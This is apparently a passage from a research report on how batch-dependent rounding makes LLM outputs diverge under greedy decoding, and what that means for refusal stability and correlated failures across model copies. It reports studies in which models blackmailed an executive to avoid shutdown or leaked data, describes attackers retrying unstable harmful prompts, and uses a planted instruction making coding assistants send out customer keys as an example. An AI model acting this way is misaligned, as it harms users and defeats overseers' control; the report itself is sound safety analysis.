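| Voxtral | 4.08 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | 100% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | 87% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | 83% |

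Even at the lowest average margin, refusal openings are about 20 times as probable as compliance openings. That margin is six times the largest gap at which batching flipped a token in the GSM8K test. But Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral answered about a third or more of the harmful requests, so some individual requests may well have been close to a tie despite the averages. The first token alone also does not determine whether a model complies. When Foo and Lee altered the models internally to lower the margin by 5.6 to 7.7, 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals became harmful answers, but none of DeSTA's did.

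Text models show a similar pattern. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. If "I" has a probability of 0.95 for a particular request, no other token can have more than 0.05, so the logit gap is at least 2.9. After harmless requests, probability was spread more evenly over different openings. Near-ties may be more common there, but many would be between two ways of starting a helpful answer.

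Sampling at a high temperature is another way to test how firm refusals are. A temperature of 2.0 halves every gap between token scores, and tokens are then picked at random, which is a much larger disturbance than rounding. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 91.9% of greedy refusals remained refusals under this sampling in seven models. However, depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got a coherent answer in at least one of ten samples. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch itself and estimated that this genuinely changed behaviour in only about 0.16% of cases.

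These measurements mostly concern refusals, whereas a joint failure requires many copies to comply with a harmful instruction. The flip condition is the same in both directions, so the size of the lead matters in the same way when a model is about to comply. An attack that barely succeeds may leave the model near a tie, where rounding differences could make some copies refuse. An attack that works for thousands of customers must produce a lead large enough to survive differences in their files and conversations, which usually change the logits far more than rounding does.

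## How far one changed token alters the answer

Rounding differences change only a small share of tokens under greedy decoding, but a long answer often contains at least one changed token. Depending on the text that follows, two answers that diverge where the top tokens were nearly tied may differ only in wording, or they may reach different conclusions or lead to different actions.

### How a flip spreads

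Two copies given the same prompt have identical contexts until they first choose different tokens, so up to that point their logits differ only because of rounding. Each copy then adds its own token to its context and continues a different text, so their logits can differ by much more than rounding alone would cause.

Suppose two copies of a coding assistant reach a near-tie between "Sending" and "Checking", and rounding shifts each logit by only 0.05, enough that one copy writes "Sending" and the other writes "Checking". After "Sending", the next token might have a logit of 20 for "the" and 12 for "with", so the reply continues "Sending the keys". After "Checking", the logits might be 15 for "the" and 19 for "with", so the reply continues "Checking with you first". The logit of "with" is now 7 higher in the second copy, 140 times the original change, and neither copy is near a tie.

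The fortyfold jump in stored errors that Chu and colleagues measured at the first flip fits this account.

After a flip, the two assistants can also keep diverging even if they later share a batch and the server's load never changes again. Their contexts still differ at the flipped token, so they will meet different near-ties in the rest of their texts. But the texts can return to the same content. One biography of Feynman can mention "Queens, New York" and another "New York City", and both can then give the same account of his education.

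### Changes of wording

Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 texts about Feynman from one prompt and got 80 different versions. The texts first split into two groups at the 103rd token. If each later split divided one group in two, reaching 80 versions took another 78 splits, all within the remaining 897 tokens. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, so the batch caused the splits.

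Very few of the texts matched each other. If text $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the runs, two runs drawn at random match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max}\sum_i p_i = p_{\max} = 0.078$$

because the most common text appeared 78 times. At least 92% of such pairs therefore differ somewhere, though the lab did not count how many disagreed about Feynman's life.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) measures differences in both the text and the meaning of outputs on data-processing tasks. At temperature zero, the text differed about 1% to 7% of the time, depending on the workload. A language model judged the outputs equivalent in meaning more than 99% of the time. If those judgments were right, at least six in seven of the differences on the workload with the 7% rate were only in wording.

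### Changes of answer

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to separate wording from meaning, because a program can extract the chosen option and ignore the rest. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) did this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They tested five models, now old, on eight tasks, running each question ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They calculated the share of questions for which all ten texts were identical, and the share for which all ten extracted answers were the same. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different texts but the same answer.

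These are some of the results for prompts that included worked examples:

| Task | GPT-4o: same text | GPT-4o: same answer | Llama-3-70B: same text | Llama-3-70B: same answer | Mixtral-8x7B: same text | Mixtral-8x7B: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path return to its start? | 46.0% | 99.6% | 64.0% | 98.4% | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| Which edit of a name is funny? | 0% | 95.2% | 10.8% | 94.4% | 24.8% | 70.4% |
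| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 22.4% | 73.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 0% | 69.5% | 0.7% | 23.4% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o did not produce the same text all ten times for any question about funny names or college mathematics. It still gave the same answer all ten times for 95% of the questions about names, but for only half of the mathematics questions.

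Atil and colleagues also ran GPT-4o ten times on 100 mathematics questions. It was right in all ten runs on 44 questions, wrong in all ten on 12, and right in only some runs on the other 44. Scores for whole runs varied much less, by at most about 15 percentage points in any of the tests, because when one run missed questions that another got right, it usually also got right some that the other missed.

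Longer outputs tended to vary more, in both text and answer. When the prompt included worked examples, models gave more consistent answers on tasks where they were more accurate.

Rounding may not have caused all this variation. The models ran on servers that the researchers didn't control, and a provider could have used different hardware or software for different runs. Llama 3 8B gave identical results when the researchers ran it on their own GPUs without the usual serving optimisations, which fits the batching explanation. The greater stability of their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also fits, because its server probably wasn't handling other customers' requests.

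The rules for extracting answers may have added some variation. Atil and colleagues warn that many of these rules are hard-coded, so an unusual phrasing could make the program record a different answer when only the wording had changed. In one test without worked examples, the table lists a higher rate of identical texts (97.2%) than of identical answers (95.6%) for GPT-3.5. Identical texts should always give identical answers, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

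A deployed program that reads a model's output can have the same problem. If it requires the answer in a fixed format, a change of wording that a person would ignore can make it fail or take the wrong action.

### How often a changed text changes the result

Verma measured both effects on the same questions under more controlled conditions. Three models answered five sets of 200 GSM8K questions with prefix caching off and then on. The wrong-to-right column follows from the other results:

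| Model | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but some individual answers switched between right and wrong. This happened in about one in 16 changed texts for the two Qwen models and about one in nine for Llama. In some of the other changed texts, one wrong answer may have replaced another, but these figures exclude such cases.

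Verma did not run the same comparison for changes in batch size. The results probably apply there too, because once a token has changed, the model continues from the new token whatever caused the change.

When a model writes text before its answer, a changed token has more chances to affect that answer. When Blagojevich and Sunderland had models pick one option from a list without writing anything first, changing the batch size altered 0.33% and 0.62% of the choices. In Verma's test, where the models worked through each problem in writing, between 2.2% and 4.9% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The models and tasks also differed, so text length is not the only possible explanation for the higher rate.

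### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out much longer working before they answer, often thousands of tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared two such models with two ordinary ones across their 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 settings in bfloat16, first for accuracy and then for the length of the answer to a given problem:

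| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Length, AIME'24 | Length, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens | 2,774 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 9,349 tokens | 4,015 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 211 tokens | 53 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 119 tokens | 124 tokens |

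In float32, almost all of this variation disappeared. Each model had the same accuracy on AIME'24 in all 12 settings. On MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.23 points, and the standard deviation of output length was about 140 tokens for the reasoning models and less than three tokens for the others.

Answer length varies much more in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, partly because Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. But on AIME'24, the length of a reasoning model's answer typically varied by more than four times the ordinary models' limit. For the reasoning model based on Qwen, the 12 texts first differed at token 46 on average in bfloat16 and at token 430 in float16, so almost all of the reasoning comes after the first flip. The model can then choose another method or spend more time checking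 its work.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. One AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the larger MATH500, the reasoning models varied only slightly more than the others.

As in the other tests, a steady average can hide answers that changed. If the problems vary independently, the standard deviation gives a rough idea of how many did. Let $N$ be the number of problems, $s$ the standard deviation of accuracy, and $p_i$ the probability that the model solves problem $i$ in a randomly chosen setting. Then

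$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

One of two settings solves problem $i$ and the other fails it with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. The expected share of problems on which they disagree is therefore

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i 2p_i(1-p_i) = 2Ns^2$$

For MATH500, this gives about 11% and 25% for the two reasoning models, and 7% and 9% for the ordinary ones. These estimates are rough, because 12 settings are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but they suggest that many more answers changed than the small changes in accuracy would imply.

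A few unusual results probably inflated the largest figure in the table, 9.15 points on AIME'24. The same formula gives a $D$ of 50% for it, which is the most that independent variation allows and would mean that the model had an even chance of solving every problem. With four L40S GPUs, the standard deviation across the three batch sizes was 13.5 points, while in the other three GPU arrangements it was between 3.3 and 5.8.

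### Agents that use tools

In an agent, a changed text can also change what the model reads next, because the software turns the text into an action and adds the result to the context. An action can also change stored notes and the files the agent can reach, which Hydari and Iqbal also count as part of the agent's state.

Suppose one changed token makes one coding assistant open a configuration file while another opens a test file. Each then has hundreds of lines in its context that the other has not seen. If the first assistant also edits the configuration, their copies of the project differ, and the same test can pass for one assistant and fail for the other. Because this difference is in the files, it remains even if the assistant starts again with an empty context.

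Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on software agents. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on GitHub, with automated tests to check each fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a recommended temperature. This gave 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the mean share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs:

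| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

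Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as under deliberate sampling. In ten greedy runs with R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks.

Results on individual tasks varied much more than these totals. Applying the formula above to the temperature-zero results suggests that two runs of the same agent disagree on roughly 10% to 32% of tasks, depending on the combination. For example, Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks in a single greedy attempt, but about 60% in at least one of five attempts. This was the largest gain from retrying among all 12 configurations, including those run at temperatures above zero.

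Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between runs. With nano-agent, the median token at which two runs diverged moved from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B, and from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview. These positions are still very early in attempts that can involve hundreds of tool calls, so most of the work comes after the runs diverge.

Bjarnason and colleagues compare two greedy runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, which was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, the tool in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". After these similar sentences, the runs made different first tool calls. The first run searched inside one file, whose location the model had guessed correctly, and the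 second searched the whole directory. The first run then inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. The second examined more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

One pair of runs isn't enough to prove that the 94th token decided the outcome, since each run must have reached other near-ties between tokens afterwards. In this pair, though, a difference in wording became a difference in action within one step of the agent's loop.

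Rounding may not explain all of the variation at temperature zero. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own A100 GPUs but used Devstral-2 through its developer's service, where they could not see the hardware or software. Tools can also respond differently from one run to the next, but this is unlikely to explain the first split. In the Django example, the model was still reasoning at token 94 and had not called a tool, so most splits at around token 32 or 56 probably also came before any tool had run.

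Longer tasks give small differences more chances to change the result. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that makes four classifications in a row, each stable 95% of the time. If the classifications vary independently, all four are stable only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation between runs on tasks involving several applications and the least on simple operations in one application. It attributes this to the number of decision points at which runs can diverge. Its results do not separate rounding from other causes of divergence.

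### Sources of variation outside the model

Even with exact arithmetic, two agents given the same request could behave differently. Hydari and Iqbal list several other places where variation enters, and ways to control it:

| Source | Example for a coding assistant | How to repeat a run |
|---|---|---|
| Building the context | A search adds different notes or files to the prompt | Save the exact context and reuse it |
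| Parsing and control | A request times out, and the software retries it or uses a fallback | Fix the parser, the rules and the timing, where possible |
| Tools and surroundings | A web page or database has changed since the last run | Use snapshots or recorded results |
| Model service | The provider has changed the model version | Run the model on one's own servers |

Fixing a random seed does not stop a web page from changing or a request from timing out. Such events change the model's input directly, so they can alter its answer even without a near-tie between candidate tokens.

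They also make it hard to measure the effect of rounding in a deployed agent. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to give two copies the same saved context and the same recorded tool results for as long as their actions matched. Once their actions differed, the recordings would no longer cover both copies, and the experimenter would need to run each copy in its own identical environment.

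### Different routes to the same result

Divergence is usually cosmetic when a question has one clear answer, the response is short, and no program depends on its exact wording. This was the case for the data-processing outputs and for GPT-4o's answers to the path questions, which agreed 99.6% of the time although fewer than half of the texts matched. Divergence is much more likely to matter when the model is near the limit of its ability, works at length before answering, or takes many actions that affect one another.

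Even then, runs that diverge often reach the same result. At a temperature of 0.2, Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 49.1% of tasks in all five attempts and 23.8% in none. All five attempts therefore had the same outcome on 73% of tasks, although deliberate sampling normally makes such runs diverge within the first few dozen tokens. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at a temperature of 1.0, all five attempts had the same outcome on 63% of tasks, and three quarters of those outcomes were failures. In SaaS-Bench, Doubao got the same low score of 0.10 in all three runs of an expense-reimbursement task.

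Two agents can pass the same tests by taking different actions, since different fixes can both work. But a task may also require every agent to take the same step. Suppose flips lead 1,000 coding assistants to open different files and write different notes. If the project needs the library whose installation page contains the planted instruction, most of them will still open that page. An earlier flip protects a customer only if it keeps the assistant away from the page, or changes its context enough that it no longer follows the instruction.

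## Effects on refusals and harmful answers

Variation in responses to a harmful request matters when it changes whether the model refuses or complies. Near-ties between a refusal and a compliant opening seem to be rare, but a token flip later in the text can also change what the model provides. Two studies therefore classified whole responses at temperature zero and counted label flips, such as a change from refusal to compliance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found that between 4.9% and 12.0% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once in five runs. Kadadekar compared responses in different batches and estimated a rate of about 0.16%. Much of the gap arises because the studies counted different things.

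### Five runs of each prompt

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. The requests were direct, without the extra text that attackers add to get past a model's safety training. Four models answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acted as judge and labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance (a hedged answer with warnings) or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label:

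| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Each of the five runs used a different random seed, but the seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so the flips at temperature zero must come from the computation or from the judge. The models ran on A100 GPUs with a batch size of 32, using vLLM without any settings that force determinism.

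On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding reduced the flip rate most for Llama, to less than a quarter of its rate at temperature 1. Qwen 3 8B's rate fell only to about two thirds of its temperature 1 rate.

### How often a changed text changed the label

Most changes in the text left the label the same. For two of the models, Larsen compared the five greedy texts for each prompt byte for byte. All five were identical for 643 prompts (73.4%) with Llama 3.1 8B and for 154 (17.6%) with Qwen 2.5 7B.

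These prompts also provide a test of the judge, because identical texts should get identical labels. The judge gave mixed labels to one of the 643 Llama prompts and nine of the 154 Qwen prompts. Subtracting these known errors leaves the flips that accompanied a change in the text:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with more than one label | 45 | 81 |
| Prompts with more than one label but identical texts | 1 | 9 |
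| Prompts with more than one label and varied texts | 44 | 72 |
| All prompts with varied texts | 233 | 722 |
| Share of varied texts with a varied label | 18.9% | 10.0% |

(The figure of 45 follows from Llama's flip rate of 5.1%.)

The shares in the last row are upper limits, because the judge presumably also made mistakes on texts that varied. At the same error rate as on Qwen's identical texts, 5.8% of prompts, these mistakes alone would produce about 42 flips among the 722 prompts, more than half of the 72. For Llama, the same calculation gives less than one flip. Both estimates are rough, since varied texts may be harder to classify than identical ones.

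Qwen's answers varied in text on three times as many prompts as Llama's, but changed label on fewer than twice as many. Much of Qwen's additional variation was therefore only in the wording.

Uniform openings may help explain this. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". After that opening, a token flip can easily change the model's explanation or suggested alternatives, but it is less likely to turn the response into a harmful answer. At a temperature of 2.0, though, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those still refused, with different wording.

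### Errors by the judge

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so sampling probably caused some of its inconsistent labels. A judge using greedy decoding would be more consistent, but it would still be subject to the same rounding differences as the models it judges.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often model judges changed their verdict when they evaluated the same material again. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature zero. GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and the model was still inconsistent on seven of 29 questions at temperature zero. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges running at temperature zero picked the safer of two responses. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs, while Mistral 8x7B changed none.

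*Safer or Luckier?* points out that a vote can change only if the judge gave the two options similar logits, so a changed vote may mean the responses were about equally safe. Judges are therefore probably least consistent on borderline responses. This makes label flips hard to interpret, because a model close to complying is also likely to produce borderline responses.

Judges can also apply different standards. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. Where they disagreed, Claude gave the more compliant label about four times in five. Claude labelled 940 of the responses that Llama 70B considered refusals as full compliance, and the reverse happened six times.

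Larsen then kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. The share of prompts that flipped, counting all four temperatures together, fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen notes that this filter also removes borderline responses that the model actually produced on some runs and not on others, so the drop does not measure judge error.

### Which requests are unstable

Larsen's analysis by topic combines all 20 responses to each prompt, so it mostly reflects deliberate sampling. It counts a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses have the same label:

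| Topic | Prompts | Share unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | 112 | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0% |

One request for copyrighted text got two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones. Larsen suggests that the models are uncertain whether reproducing such text is harmful.

These shares imply about 132 unstable prompts in the four categories, but Larsen's highest overall rate for a model by this definition, 14.3%, implies only 125. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so some may have been in two categories. Even so, copyright requests would account for most of the unstable prompts.

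The variation is therefore greatest where a harmful answer would usually do the least damage. Disagreement between copies about whether to reproduce a song lyric does little to protect against a request for working malware. Prompts with openly dangerous words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable, but the correlation was weak (0.18). In all four models, prompts that got more compliant answers also tended to be less stable.

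An attacker can exploit unstable prompts by retrying. Larsen found that the median expected number of attempts was two among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once. This figure combines all four temperatures, so it would probably be higher under greedy decoding.

### Comparing batches directly

Kadadekar deliberately changed the batch and compared the resulting labels for each prompt in four studies, all with greedy decoding. In the first study, three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass refusals, and questions that test for bias. Ordinary questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control, to show whether batching affected answers to safety prompts more than other answers.

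An automated scorer's label changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the controls. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and accepted 17 (27%) as real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as when the model refused both times but in different words. Kadadekar calculates from this that real flips occurred in about 0.16% of the full set. No second reviewer checked these decisions.

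A larger study covered 15 models and 127,224 records. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Safety labels changed about as often as control labels (a ratio of 0.94), so the difference in the initial study did not hold more generally. The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

The best predictor of a model's rate of safety flips was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.909. The two models whose texts Larsen compared fit this pattern, since Qwen had more varied texts and more label flips than the other model.

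The rates for the 15 models come from automated scoring. If only 27% of the flips were real here too, the most fragile model's rate would be about 0.6% instead of 2.39%.

### Flips towards and away from refusal

A label flip can make a response safer or less safe. Kadadekar's studies do not agree on which is more common:

| Study | Flips to the safer label | Flips to the less safe label |
|---|---|---|
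| Three small models | 18 | 26 |
| Fifteen models | 159 | 81 |
| Batches with different neighbouring requests | 3 | 28 |

The last study kept the batch size at eight and changed the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect on safety, but it could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the server had processed the requests together. Most of the 31 flips were towards unsafe answers, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the flips were independent (the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share is 75% to 97%).

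There is no obvious reason why rounding errors would favour refusing or answering, so one would expect about as many flips in each direction over many unrelated prompts. The uneven counts may arise because several comparisons can share a baseline. Suppose a model answers a borderline request when it runs alone but refuses it in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If each batch size is counted separately, this one prompt adds five flips towards refusal. These flips would not be independent, and a few such prompts could tilt the total.

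Whether rounding increases or reduces harmful answers seems to depend on the models and prompts, so it would be wrong to conclude from this evidence that it does either on average.

### Batch-invariant kernels as a causal test

The comparisons above show that labels can change when the batch changes, but they do not prove that rounding is the cause. The cause could instead be, for example, a busy server cutting off or mishandling some requests. Kadadekar tested the rounding explanation with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

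The test used 55 cases in which a change of batch had appeared to change the label. Kadadekar ran them again on an H100 with vLLM's standard kernels and with its batch-invariant ones:

| Kernels | Cases | Text changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The prompts, models, GPU and software were the same in both conditions, so the difference is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused the 22 flips. Fifteen of them went in the same direction as in the original study.

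Kadadekar chose cases that had flipped before, so the 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often flips happen. Some of the 22 may also be scoring errors, since most of the flips in the hand review were. Batch-invariant kernels would remove these false flips too, because a rule-based scorer gives identical texts the same label. The test covers three models of up to 3 billion parameters on one version of vLLM. It shows only that the answers stopped changing, which could mean that a prompt gets a refusal every time or a harmful answer every time.

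### Why the estimates differ

The lowest rate in Larsen's table, 4.9%, is about 30 times Kadadekar's 0.16%. Three differences in counting account for much of this.

Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any of its five responses has a different label, whereas Kadadekar compares two responses at a time. Larsen's figures can be converted to a rate for pairs. For Llama at temperature zero, 5.1% of prompts flipped, and on average 98.5% of responses had their prompt's most common label. The other 1.5% of responses all belong to the flipped prompts, so those prompts averaged about 1.5 responses out of five without the most common label. Five responses form ten pairs. Four of those pairs differ if one response has a different label from the other four, and six differ if the responses split three to two. Roughly half of the pairs for flipped prompts therefore differ, which gives a rate of 2.5% for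 a single pair of Llama runs. The same calculation gives 2.4% for Gemma and 5.7% for Qwen 3.

Larsen's flip rates are also higher because the answers were sorted into three labels instead of two: refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Merging partial compliance with full compliance lowered the average flip rate across all temperatures from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead lowered the rate to 11.4%.

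Finally, Kadadekar's figure excludes the scoring errors that the reviewer found, while Larsen's rates include the judge's mistakes. Applying each correction in turn, with the same ratios at temperature zero, gives a rough comparison:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five responses differs, three labels | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| Two responses differ, three labels | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Two responses differ, two labels | 1.1% | 4.1% |
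| Two responses differ, two labels, 27% of flips real | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The last row is two to seven times Kadadekar's estimate, instead of 30 to 75 times, but the correction may be too large. Larsen's judge was a language model, not Kadadekar's automated scorer, and made almost no known errors on Llama's texts. Judges also tend to disagree about partial compliance, so the last step corrects for some errors that merging the labels had already removed.

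Differences in prompts and models probably explain part of the remaining difference. More than a tenth of Larsen's prompts are requests for copyrighted text, on which the models were least consistent, while many of Kadadekar's safety prompts are questions about bias. The number format may also matter. Kadadekar used float16, in which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found about one seventh as many token flips as in bfloat16. Larsen does not state the format, but models of this kind commonly run in bfloat16.

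Both studies have a single author and use small models. Larsen's have at most 12 billion parameters, and most of Kadadekar's evidence comes from models with 1 to 3 billion. All the models they name are dense. Large mixture-of-experts models might flip more often, because a change in the chosen experts can shift the logits further. They might instead flip less often if their safety training makes refusals more decisive. Larsen's prompts don't include jailbreaks, which are designed to move a model from refusal to compliance and may leave it closer to a tie between the two.

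### Other repeated tests of harmful answers

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) had each model answer 90 safety prompts 100 times at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, classified 5.4% of the responses from Gemma 3N E4B and 1.3% of those from GPT-OSS 20B as harmful.

These averages don't show how often the label of a given prompt changed. Gemma would have a rate of about 5.4% if five of the 90 prompts produced a harmful answer every time and the others never did. It would have the same rate if every prompt produced a harmful answer in about one of every 19 runs. Copies of the model would always fail together in the first case and rarely in the second.

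Broadwater reports that fewer prompts were free of failures in the 100-run test than in an earlier three-run test. This would follow if labels varied between runs, but something else seems to have changed too. On a scale where a refusal scores 1, a response without a clear refusal 0.5 and a harmful one 0, Gemma averaged 0.978 in the three-run test, while the label rates from the 100-run test give about 0.876. The prompts and temperature were the same, and extra runs make an average more precise but should not move it this far. The server or the judging may have differed between the tests.

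The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 5.4% of the time when only harmful responses counted, and 19.5% when responses that did not clearly refuse counted too. A label flip can therefore mean anything from no longer refusing explicitly to giving dangerous instructions.

In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) gave six models a scenario in which someone asks an insider for financial advice that would break insider-trading law. They found 3–10% variation between runs at temperature zero, but changing the temperature had a much larger effect. DeepSeek gave the illegal advice about 3% of the time at temperature zero and about 50% at 0.5. Mistral gave it less often as the temperature rose, so sampling prevented some harmful answers that the model would otherwise have given. The Claude and GPT models almost never gave the advice at any temperature.

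### Harmful actions by agents

Refusal tests measure what a model writes in answer to a request. They do not measure harmful actions, such as a coding assistant sending out its customer's keys, which may occur even when the user has not asked for anything harmful. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated greedy runs of coding agents, but they measured whether the agents fixed a bug.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate in decisions such as hiring. When it repeated the same call at temperature zero, the agent took the same action 99.5% of the time and gave the candidate the same score 97.3% of the time. The small differences in scores seldom changed the decision. However, these were single decisions about a short profile, not long tasks.

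The best-known tests of harmful agent behaviour place a model in a simulated company. In Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* tests, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the blackmail scenario with seven smaller models. In the scenario, an agent reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Each model ran the scenario 100 times at temperature 1.0. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs and Ministral 8B in 18%, while three models never did. Ministral mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 99 of its 100 runs, including nearly all of those in which it did not blackmail him.

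These differences come from deliberate sampling. No study found so far repeats an agentic-misalignment test many times under greedy decoding, and the sampled rates do not predict the result. If rounding never affected the decision, Ministral would blackmail the executive in all 100 greedy runs or in none. But the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and rounding could change a token in that reasoning and lead to a different decision, as seems to have happened with the coding agents. Greedy runs might then split in about the same proportions as the sampled runs, or they might favour one action much more heavily.

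Such a test would need to separate the effects of rounding from measurement errors. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) measures how often models in these scenarios commit murder or copy themselves or data out of the company. It found that an earlier grader had reported about twice as many murders as it should have. In addition, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two sets of results shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both in the same session.

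## How much correlation between copies remains

Failures are correlated if copies of a model fail together more often than independent copies with the same failure rate would. Engineers worked out the mathematics for this comparison in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether separately written programs for the same task would fail on the same inputs. The rate at which labels flip does not directly measure how often copies fail together, because two copies can also agree by both refusing.

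### Eckhardt and Lee's model

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce for each input. If each program failed independently on one input in 1,000, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Hardware designers often assume this independence because components wear out separately. Software faults are design mistakes, though, and different teams may make mistakes on the same difficult input.

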